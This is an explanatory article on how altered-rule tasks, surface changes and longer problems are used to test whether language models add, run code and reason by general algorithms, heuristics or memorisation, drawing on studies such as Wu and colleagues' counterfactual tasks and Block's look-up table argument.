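# How altered rules, surface changes and longer problems test whether AI systems use algorithms or heuristics

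## Algorithms, heuristics and why a good score cannot tell them apart

An artificial intelligence system can reach a correct answer by carrying out a general procedure, by combining many rough rules that usually agree, or by recalling the answer from its training. Experimenters use behavioural tests to try to find out which method a system uses without examining its internal workings. They change a problem in a controlled way and check whether the system still answers correctly. The method matters mainly for problems that nobody has tried yet. A student who memorised last year's exam gets the same mark on it as a student who knows the subject, but will probably do worse on next year's.

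Researchers in this field use terms loosely, so a few definitions help. A system's *route* is the internal process that takes it from a problem to its answer. An *algorithm* is a general procedure that, if carried out correctly, gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. A *heuristic* is a rule that works for a limited range of inputs and can fail outside it. A *bag of heuristics* is a set of many narrow rules whose outputs combine to produce an answer, with no single general procedure behind them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) applied this phrase to how language models do arithmetic. *Memorisation* is recall of an answer stored during training.

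### Three machines that add

Take three machines, each of which adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 and never makes a mistake.

The first stores all 10,000 sums (100 possible first numbers times 100 possible second numbers). For 47 + 38 it finds the right entry and prints 85.

The second machine adds 47 and 38 using two rules. One uses only the last digits: 7 and 8 give a sum that ends in 5. The other estimates the sum by rounding both numbers to the nearest multiple of five and looking up the sum of the results, which for 45 and 40 is 85. Rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4 and the true sum lies between 81 and 89. Only 85 in that range ends in 5. This works for every pair below 100, because nine consecutive numbers never include two with the same last digit. The machine needs only 100 stored facts about last digits and 441 about rounded sums, since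 there are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100.

The third machine uses the carrying method that children learn at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 1, 4 and 3 to get 8.

All three score 10,000 out of 10,000. No exam made up of two-digit sums separates them, however long the exam is, because there is no two-digit sum on which they differ. They part company only when the problem leaves that range:

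| Problem | Stored sums | Last digit plus size estimate | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 347 + 238 | no entry | ends in 5, size unknown | 585 |
| 47 + 38 in base 9 | 85 | 85 | 86 |

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. Seven and eight make fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the machine writes 6 and carries 1. The third machine gets 86 only if it can change the point at which it carries. A machine that can carry only at ten would print 85 like the others, and that possibility makes it harder to interpret the experiments in which researchers gave language models sums in unfamiliar bases.

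The definition of an algorithm covers inputs "of a stated kind", so whether a machine has one depends on which inputs are meant. The second machine is right about every pair below 100, so it has an algorithm for those pairs. It relies on heuristics only relative to the wider job of adding whole numbers. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) explored this point in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* with an imaginary "Summation Room", where a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person has a pamphlet containing a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, each built on the one before, for working through the columns from right to left. Levesque holds that somebody who learns the pamphlet has learned to add, whether or not they know it.

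Levesque then considers a version that handles two digits at a time, with a 100 × 100 table. That table contains the same 10,000 sums as the first machine, yet he counts the person who uses it as adding, only in base 100. His criterion is "a general competence", so neither the size of a table nor the fact that someone memorised it settles whether they are adding. A reader of the pamphlet needs perhaps one extra page to handle longer lists and longer numbers, whereas a table of answers alone includes nothing about how to handle them.

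### Language models, briefly

Most of the systems researchers now test this way are large language models. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes them as systems that use the transformer architecture, learn from a large body of text and do everything, including mathematics and coding, by predicting the next token. A token is a chunk of text, often shorter than a word. In an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), the word "strawberry" may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry".

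A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. The final layer's output is used to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that govern these steps, so that the predictions fit the training text better. Engineers don't write in a routine for addition, so whatever method a model uses for 47 + 38 developed because something like it improved the model's predictions during training.

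Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to say whether a given test question, or a near copy, was included. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. They also point out that a model can print a correct sum that was not in its training data, so a correct output does not prove memorisation.

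A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A single pass through the model's layers allows only a fixed amount of computation, but written steps let the model use earlier results as input to later ones. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described lines of 4 to 1,024 people to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 using statements in scrambled order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked which of the two people at the ends was in front. The model was right 77.1% of the time without a chain of thought, 97.7% with a short one and 99.9% at the highest setting. A score therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the model.

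### Competence and performance

Linguists separate what a system can do from what it did on some occasion. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying knowledge, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge in practice. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected this distinction.

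His examples of competence without performance come from language and infancy. A native English speaker may blurt out "I swimmed yesterday" or lose the thread of a sentence with several nested clauses. The speaker knows how English works but had a lapse of attention or ran out of working memory. Babies drop their favourite toys because they control their hands poorly, which can make them seem ignorant of gravity. But when experimenters show them an object floating in mid-air without support, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

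Sometimes a failure persists after an obvious alternative explanation has been removed. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not start to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This failure is much better evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak, because the vocal tract cannot explain it.

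Machines have their own obstacles to performing well on tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the format of the prompt, the division of text into tokens, and limits on a model's input length and output. It describes a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but still assigns the higher probability to the right completion. In a comparison from *Deflating Deflationism*, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may have a problem closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning, because it never receives the letters one by one. A system with a correct algorithm can also make an *execution slip*, an error in a step that it usually performs correctly, such as forgetting a carry.

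*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether the distinction carries over to language models. It argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how current models handle nested clauses, and so no reason to credit them with a competence that their performance hides. That may be right about nested clauses, but it looks too strong as a general claim about language models, since GPT-5.4 gained 20 points on the line-of-people problem when it had room to write.

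The opposite mismatch, success without competence, is the older worry. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin cancers well, partly by using the presence of a ruler as a cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The line-of-people problem allows a similar shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. A person at either end of the line appears in only one statement, so if Amy's only statement puts her in front of somebody, she is at the front. With 1,024 people, a system can answer from that one statement without reading the other 1,022. GPT-5.4's score of 99.9% on this problem therefore does not show that it works out the order of the line.

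### What a result is worth

Capable systems sometimes fail and incapable ones sometimes succeed, so a result cannot be read off as a verdict. It has to be weighed, and the weighing is always a comparison. A result favours one route over a rival only to the extent that it is likelier under the first than under the second. In terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result under route A ÷ probability of the result under route B)

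Suppose a model's accuracy drops when an experimenter changes the rules of a task, and the probability of such a drop is 0.8 if the model uses a bag of heuristics and 0.4 if it uses an algorithm but is prone to execution slips. The drop is twice as likely under heuristics, so someone who thought the two equally likely should now favour heuristics at 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. That is a smaller shift than one might expect from the headline "model fails when rules change". Someone who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the algorithm should still favour it, at 2 to 1.

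If accuracy had held up, the probability of that result would have been 0.2 under the heuristic and 0.6 under the algorithm, so even odds would have become 3 to 1 for the algorithm. With these numbers, a pass shifts the odds more than a failure does.

These numbers are invented, and in a real experiment nobody knows them. Much of the disagreement over what a drop means is about the second number, the probability that a system with a sound algorithm would also have scored lower. Experimenters can reduce that probability by confirming that the model understands the new rule and has no trouble with the answer format. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the same drop favors a heuristic over an algorithm by 8 to 1.

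The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. A machine that answers 85 to the base-9 problem has given precisely the base-10 answer, which stored sums or familiar heuristics would lead one to expect and a random slip would not. (A carrying machine that missed the instruction about base 9 would print 85 too, which is one reason to check for understanding.)

A high score on the familiar task does not help tell the three adding machines apart. All three were certain to get full marks on two-digit sums, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and the score does not change the odds.

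A longer exam doesn't help either if it only contains more of the same kind of question. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber imagined drawing test conversations at random from all possible ones and requiring sensible replies in more than three quarters of them. With 1,000 conversations, a system that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of passing. Passing is therefore very strong evidence of how the system behaves over the range of questions the examiner drew from, but it doesn't directly show whether the system uses an algorithm or heuristics.

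### Block's table and the limits of storage

The best-known argument that no amount of behaviour can show how a system reaches its answers is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was challenging the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers writing down every conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps modelled on what his Aunt Bertha would say, and storing the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the search to conversations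 that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour.

This machine would pass, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints. The same argument applies to any finite set of questions, however varied. Some look-up table gives the same answers as the most impressive reasoner to every question in the set, including those the examiner could have asked but didn't.

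Block also gives a smaller example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, white on one board and black on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board, so he must finish level, with either a win and a loss or two draws. He needs to know nothing about chess beyond how to move the pieces.

Block himself raises the objection that the table would be impossibly big. He estimates that it would hold around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be conceivable. That reply seems right, but it is not much use to someone testing an actual machine, who wants to know which of the physically possible methods it uses.

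That person can rule out a table of stored answers by considering how much storage it would need. In Levesque's Summation Room, a table of answers for every list of twenty ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. Storing part of the table would barely help. With 10²⁰ entries, roughly the most that anyone could build when he wrote, the chance that the table includes a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Shieber made a similar estimate for conversation. He took the information capacity of the universe to be about 10¹²⁰ bits and generously rounded it up to 10²⁰⁰. The length of conversation that a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size, and the logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ to base 2 is about 670. English carries about one bit per character, so the table can cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than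 a minute to say. His later post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as a few seconds.

The same calculation can be done for a language model. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so any success at prediction must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, they memorised more until this capacity was full, and only then began to learn general patterns instead. Estimates vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4.

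At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. A table of all sums of two two-digit numbers takes 80,000 bits, at 8 bits per answer, so no score on two-digit sums could rule out memorisation. The table for four-digit numbers needs about 1.5 billion bits and would still fit, but the table for five-digit numbers needs about 180 billion and would not. The limit also falls between four and five digits at the lower figure of 0.8 bits per parameter. A model could compress the table, but only by exploiting some regularity in addition, and it would then be using a rule rather than just looking up answers.

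A test can rule out pure memorisation if the space of problems is large enough, the questions are drawn from it at random, and the testers know roughly how much the system can store. The same reasoning cannot rule out heuristics, because they need so little storage. Block anticipated this problem and suggested that a more practical version of his machine might combine a fairly small stock of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which picked out words such as "father" and replied with a psychiatrist's stock phrases.

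### Success across a wide range

The argument against heuristics is different. A heuristic works only under certain conditions, so if a system keeps succeeding as those conditions change, the heuristic cannot explain its success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this dependence on conditions with BERT, an early language model tested on whether one sentence follows from another. BERT tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. This heuristic worked well on common test sets, but it gives the wrong answer for pairs like "the judge thanked the witness" and "the witness thanked the judge", and BERT failed on a test set made up of such pairs.

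Success on each new kind of change strengthens the case that a system uses an algorithm. Suppose a bag of heuristics has a 50% chance of handling any one change, and an algorithm with occasional slips has a 90% chance. The probability of handling five unrelated changes is then 1/32, or about 0.03, for the bag of heuristics and 0.59 for the algorithm, so success on all five is about 19 times as likely with the algorithm. If the five changes are similar, one heuristic may handle them all, and the last four add almost no evidence.

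Yetman raises the argument from robust behaviour but calls it "too quick", because whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and surroundings one has in mind, and a heuristic can be reliable across many of them. He imagines Maha, who drives to her children's school from a new starting point. Her arrival is consistent with her having a map, trying every road, or living in a town where taking every right turn happens to lead to the school. If she doesn't arrive, she may still have had a good map but met roadworks.

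Success on unseen cases also does not show whether a model uses an algorithm or heuristics. A small transformer trained only on move lists from the board game Othello learned to produce legal moves. When researchers removed a quarter of the game tree from its training data, it still moved legally 99.98% of the time across the full game. This is strong evidence against a look-up table, which has no entries for positions left out of the training data, but a collection of heuristics about the board could produce the same result.

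The second adding machine shows how heuristics eventually run out of room. To handle three-digit numbers, it needs rounded sums for every pair of multiples of five up to 1,000, which takes 40,401 entries instead of 441. Each further digit multiplies the table by about a hundred. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model has room for the five-digit version but not the six-digit one, so the heuristic handles exactly one more digit than plain memorisation did. Splitting the rounded sums into smaller pieces and combining the results could save space, but a machine that adds the pieces from a small table and passes on what is left over is using the carrying algorithm.

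## Changing the rules of a familiar task

The machine with stored sums prints 85 for 47 + 38 in any base, so changing the rules can expose a narrow method without making the problem longer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built a general test on this idea. They took tasks that language models already did fairly well, changed one rule in each, stated the new rule in the prompt and compared the scores.

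A task under its usual rules is a *default task*, and the same task under changed rules is an *altered-rule variant*. Wu and colleagues call the variant a "counterfactual task", as do many later papers. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, object that the word has a stricter meaning in the study of causes, where a counterfactual question is about a particular past occasion. For example, a program containing a hidden number returned −1 when its input was 1, and the question is what it would have returned with the same hidden number and an input of 3. Answering requires working backwards from the −1 to the hidden number. Adding in base 9 doesn't require this kind of inference, since the prompt gives the base.

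An ordinary exam question has one part that varies, the input *x*. Wu and colleagues add a second, the world *w*, which is the set of conditions that the task takes for granted. They write a task as a function *f* that turns an input into an output under those conditions:

*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) = *y*

In arithmetic, *x* is a pair of numbers and *w* includes the base. When the task is to run a computer program, *x* is the program and *w* includes the conventions of the programming language. An ordinary test keeps *w* at its default and tries different values of *x*, any of which may have appeared in the model's training data. An altered-rule variant keeps the task *f* the same and changes the world *w*. The prompt describes the task and its input separately from the world, and the experimenter counts how often the model's answer equals *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*). If the two worlds are equally hard,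 a model with a general procedure for *f* should do about equally well in both, while a model that relies on something tied to the default world should do worse in the other.

### One sum in two bases

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. The ones digits add up to 9, which fits in one digit, so nothing carries, and the tens digits add up to 8.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The right-hand column is 7 + 2 = 9, so the adder writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so the adder again writes 0 and carries 1. The sum can be checked in base 10, where 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9 and so is written "100" in base 9.

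Wrong answers to the base-9 version can come about in several ways:

| Answer | How a system could get there | What that suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Adds in base 10 | The usual route, untouched by the new rule |
| 80 | Writes 0 in the units column, then loses the carry | The right method with an execution slip |
| 90 | Carries at nine in the units column, then writes 2 + 6 + 1 as 9 | The new rule in one column and the old rule in the next |
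| 81 | Converts to 25 and 56, adds them, and stops | Translation into base 10 without the return trip |
| 108 | Adds to get 89, then converts 89 into base 9 | The numbers in the question misread as base 10 |

Wu and colleagues released their models' responses, but for arithmetic they tabulated only accuracy, so their published figures don't show how often each kind of error occurred.

Some newer models write out their working. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. In some, the model adds 6 and 5 to get eleven, writes 4 and carries 1. In others, it converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the sum back to 146. Both methods are correct, but the second has more steps where the model could make a mistake.

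### Choosing which rule to change

For the test to work, the new rule has to change the answer. In base 9, 21 + 32 is 53, just as it is in base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction would still answer correctly. Wu and colleagues used only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, so that a model that kept adding in base 10 would score zero.

Wu and colleagues did the same with programs. Python counts positions in a list from 0, so position 1 is the second item. They described an invented language, ThonPy, which is identical except that it counts from 1. One of their test programs adds up the even numbers found at odd positions in a list. Given the list [4, 88], the program returns 88 in Python, where position 1 holds 88, and 4 in ThonPy, where position 1 holds 4. They kept the 113 test cases in which the two languages give different outputs.

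In the chess variant, knights and bishops swap starting squares, and the model has to judge whether an opening is legal. White normally begins with a bishop on f1, which can move to e2 once the pawn in front of the king has advanced. After the swap, f1 holds a knight, which cannot reach e2 in one move, and pawns still block both white bishops. Half of the openings are legal only in standard chess and half only in the variant.

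For guitar chords, the experimenters retuned one or two strings and asked where the player should press. An E minor chord contains E, G and B. On a standard guitar, whose strings are E-A-D-G-B-E, the usual shape presses the second fret on the A and D strings and leaves the others open. If the A string is tuned up to C and the D string up to F, the same shape produces a D, which does not belong in the chord. Moving one finger from the second fret of the C string to the fourth corrects this. Working that out requires knowing which note each fret produces, so having learned only chord shapes is not enough.

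Some changes are shallower. In a logic task, Wu and colleagues rewrote premises to contradict common sense, for instance by replacing dogs with headphones. A model could put "dogs" back and answer the familiar problem without reasoning about headphones. They suspect that this shortcut is one reason scores on the logic variant stayed fairly high. A similar shortcut for ThonPy, subtracting 1 from every index, fails for Python's dictionaries, which look things up by label instead of position. In a drawing task that required code for an upside-down or rotated picture, they prevented such a shortcut by banning the commands that rotate a finished drawing.

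### Matching the difficulty

If the variant is simply harder, a lower score doesn't show whether the system used an algorithm or a heuristic. Wu and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty the same but admit that this is not always possible, since there may be no objective way to measure difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit, which they write as A, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In another of their tasks, the model had to name a note of a melody in an unusual key, such as the third note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star". Musicians often recall the tune in its familiar key and then shift it, which takes one more step than the default task.

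The rule for choosing sums also introduced a small imbalance. A sum has different answers in base 9 and base 10 only if some column reaches nine, so every base-9 problem involved a carry, while about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry. But this cannot explain much of the difference in accuracy between the bases, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right without a chain of thought, including those with carries.

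### Common variants and close ones

How often a variant appears in text and how close it is to the default also affect how well models do on it. Number bases are useful for comparing these two effects. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the internet contains much more arithmetic in them than in bases 9 and 11, but 9 and 11 are closer to the default, base 10. Models should therefore do better in 8 and 16 if familiarity matters more, and better in 9 and 11 if closeness matters more.

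Nobody outside the companies that trained these models could count how often each base appeared in the training data, so "common" here is an informed guess. Wu and colleagues did not try to find variants that could not have been in the training data, and they point out that some of the pictures they asked for, such as rotated objects, are probably online. The test is too lenient to the extent that the training data included such variants.

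### Checking that the model has understood

To check whether a model had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues gave each variant a *comprehension check*, a simpler question whose answer differs under the original and new rules. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The correct answer after 18 is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still using base 10. For ThonPy, they asked for the character at index 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start, and for guitars, which notes the retuned strings produce at the first few frets.

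The check that a model has understood the changed rule has to be easy, or it will test the same skill as the task itself. ThonPy's check still involves running code, as Wu and colleagues concede, so a poor score could mean either that the model didn't understand the rule or that it is bad at running code.

A model that ignored the new rule and stayed in base 10 would score 50% on the check. Half of the base-9 questions used numbers ending in 8, where the two bases give different answers, and half used numbers ending in 0, where they give the same answer. The questions with numbers ending in 0 catch a model that carries when it shouldn't. Anthropic's Claude got 47.5% and Google's PaLM-2 got 53.5%. Because they may have ignored the new rule when adding too, their failures on base-9 sums show very little about how they add. GPT-4 got 90.0%, so the evidence about how models add comes mostly from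 GPT-4.

### What the models of 2023 scored

The study covered 11 tasks and four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest PaLM-2. The models did nearly every task twice, once with the words "Let's think step by step", which prompt a chain of thought, and once without. These are GPT-4's scores with a chain of thought, in per cent:

| Task and change | Usual rules | Altered rules | Comprehension check |
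|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running programs, counting from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Guitar chords, two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Completing a SET, number rule changed | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logical deduction, premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

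SET is a card game in which three cards belong together if, on each of four attributes, they are all the same or all different. The variant required two cards to share a number and the third to differ.

GPT-4 did worse under the altered rules on all 11 tasks. On the 53 programming problems where the counting rule matters, its first attempt worked 40.5% of the time in ThonPy, compared with 82.5% in Python. The weaker models showed a few exceptions, mostly where their scores on the default task were already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

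Poor comprehension explains only part of this. Even if GPT-4's 90% on the base-9 check meant that it would get one carry in ten wrong, it would still get a sum with two carries right 81% of the time, roughly double its actual score. In chess, there was no sign of misunderstanding.

GPT-4 scored 53.6% under the new chess rules, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every opening was legal under one set of rules and illegal under the other, so if GPT-4 had applied the standard rules with its usual accuracy of 87.8%, it would have scored about 12%. It must instead have been guessing, or following the new rules on some openings and the old ones on others.

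### Familiarity beat closeness

GPT-4 did better in the common bases than in the neighbouring ones. With a chain of thought, it scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Without one, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. The other models scored much lower but mostly showed the same pattern. The exception was Claude with a chain of thought, which scored 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11.

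If GPT-4 had one general method of addition with the base as an adjustable setting, it would have no reason to do better in base 8 than in base 9. Its better results in base 8 fit more easily with the idea that it has partly separate mechanisms for each base, and more of them for bases with more training text. Writing out the steps in base 8 lowered GPT-4's score by 22 points, which also suggests that some of its base 8 answers may have come from something like memory. Wu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for cases where step-by-step prompting hurt performance. Another possibility they raise is that the instruction made the models overcomplicate easy tasks.

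The evidence from guitar tunings is weaker. Wu and colleagues highlight "drop-D" tuning, a popular alternative in which the player lowers the bottom string from E to D. GPT-4 scored 25.8% with drop-D, its best result on an altered tuning, and 24.2% with the next best, a tuning that hardly anyone uses. With 120 chords, that is a difference of two chords. Distance from standard tuning had a clearer effect, and GPT-4 did worst when the experimenters retuned two strings.

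In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on familiarity without changing any rule of arithmetic. Accuracy dropped substantially when they wrote the numbers in scripts or formats that are rare in training text. Providing a few worked examples, or a list matching unfamiliar numerals to familiar ones, restored much of the lost accuracy.

### What sixteen examples did

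Wu and colleagues also showed GPT-4 worked examples in the prompt, each adding the numbers one column at a time. In base 9, its accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 8, accuracy reached 97.3% with a single example. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered accuracy, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits, but sixteen examples brought it to 86.9% and 88.7% respectively.

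Wu and colleagues stress that the improvement levelled off, leaving a substantial gap in bases 9, 11 and 16, and they doubt that more examples would close it. They may be right, but the improvement was still large. Sixteen examples closed about four fifths of the gap in base 9 and all of it in base 8, where GPT-4 matched its base-10 score of 99.9%. The examples can't have supplied a full addition table for base 9, because sixteen two-digit sums contain at most 32 pairs of digits and the table has 45 (counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one). GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed, and the original prompt failed to bring it out.

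### Why reasoning and reciting can coexist

Wu and colleagues ask in their title whether models reason or recite, and they conclude that models do both, in proportions that vary. GPT-4 scored 38.6% on base-9 addition. It would have scored zero if it had only recited, since the problems were designed so that every base-10 answer was wrong, and it should have scored near 98% if it had only used a general procedure.

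Models that were better at a default task were also usually better at its variant. Similarly, chords that were hard for GPT-4 on a standard guitar were also hard for it on a retuned one. When it had to find two missing cards for a SET instead of one, its score fell from 100% to 24% under the usual rule and from 61% to 6% under the altered rule. Wu and colleagues infer that some skill carries over and that ordinary test scores are still of some use in predicting performance on variants. They add that the correlation need not be causal. For example, a chord with more notes to place is harder on any guitar, whatever method the model uses.

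The pattern did not hold in a task about the layout of a room. The prompt defined north, south, east and west as directions on a grid, and the model had to place three objects. GPT-4 with a chain of thought did best under the usual definitions, at 98%, but it also relied on them most. When the directions were rotated 180 degrees, it scored 9%, below the 17% expected from guessing. PaLM-2 scored 84% under the usual definitions and 91% under the rotated ones.

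Wu and colleagues also treat the effect of longer numbers as evidence of reciting, but this evidence seems weaker than they suggest. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the gentler fall in base 10 to memorisation, since looking up a long sum is no harder than looking up a short one. But GPT-4's error rate in base 10 rose about ninefold, from 1.8% to 16.6%, so length did make a difference. A column-by-column method with occasional slips would produce the same gentle decline.

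"Reciting" is also a broad term here. The gap shows that part of GPT-4's success on default tasks depended on the default conditions, but not whether that part came from stored answers, a set of heuristics, or a correct carrying algorithm that worked only in base ten.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the model, and small models still show a large one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, that had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When a rule that contradicted known facts replaced the familiar one, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%. Each lost a little under half of its score. GPT-4 had lost about 60% of its score on base-9 addition in 2023, although the tasks were different.

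The most similar later test of arithmetic gave more mixed results. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on problems in base 10 and base 7, with numbers of one to ten digits. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and each had 32 attempts at every problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but in base-7 multiplication the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems.

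Much of that 40% may be due to a limit on length rather than to the base. Multiplying ten-digit numbers takes many steps, and Liu and colleagues cut off each attempt at 10,240 tokens. Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, and in at least one of the study's conditions the average equalled the limit, so practically every attempt was cut off. Addition is a fairer comparison with the 2023 study. On three-digit base-7 sums, the smallest model got only 8% right on its first attempt, but 98% right at least once in 32 attempts. A model with no usable method for base 7 would be very unlikely to do that, so it seems to have failed on those sums mainly because it was unreliable.

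Two studies extended ThonPy's approach by giving models the formal rules of a programming language and then changing those rules. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) compared swapping the meanings of familiar keywords with replacing the keywords with unfamiliar symbols. Swapping meanings lowered performance far more, as one would expect if the old meanings interfere with the new ones. Models built for reasoning did better when given the rules. For other models, a chain of thought helped under the standard rules but not under the swapped ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether open models could use the supplied rules to find errors in programs. The models did especially badly under both kinds of change.

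The evidence on stronger models is harder to compare with GPT-4's scores. Vashishtha and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet predicted a program's output well when the prompt stated every value. The models' accuracy fell by 25 to 40% only when they had to infer a hidden value. This suggests that following an explicitly stated change had become fairly easy for them, though the change was to a program's input rather than to the rules of its language.

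Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, reused the 2023 arithmetic problems with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 for the outcome under the changed base, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4. These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's much lower score in base 9, because they are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong items, and because the prompt included a correct diagram of how the quantities in each problem depend on one another. Yang and colleagues also gave no matching score for the same sums in base 10, so it is unclear how many of the 17 points GPT-5 lost were due to the change of base.

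## Other reasons for a drop under changed rules

A system that uses a correct algorithm can also score lower when the rules change. The new version may take more steps or require a minor skill that the old one didn't. What the system has learned about the world may also interfere. Each of these possibilities makes a drop in score weaker evidence that the system uses heuristics.

In the simplest case, scores can drop because the changed rules add a step. For example, a musician playing "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in D major might recall the third note in C major, a G, and move it up to A. Suppose the musician recalls the tune correctly 95% of the time and transposes correctly 80% of the time. The score falls from 95% to 76%, though the musician used the same knowledge of the tune in both keys. An experimenter can check for this by testing the extra step on its own, or by removing it and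 seeing whether the drop disappears. Researchers tried both in a long dispute about analogies between strings of letters.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people would turn i j k l into i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. They reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem, and concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy without training on the task.

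Such problems appear on a number of web pages, however, and the ordinary alphabet appears everywhere. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the alphabet in a random order beginning x, y, l, k, and printed it in the prompt. In some problems they also used steps of two letters instead of one. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3 held up only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting a string, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem. The check that GPT-3 had understood the new alphabet was lenient, though. It required only 30% of GPT-3's original accuracy, and GPT-3 still fell short on one type of problem.

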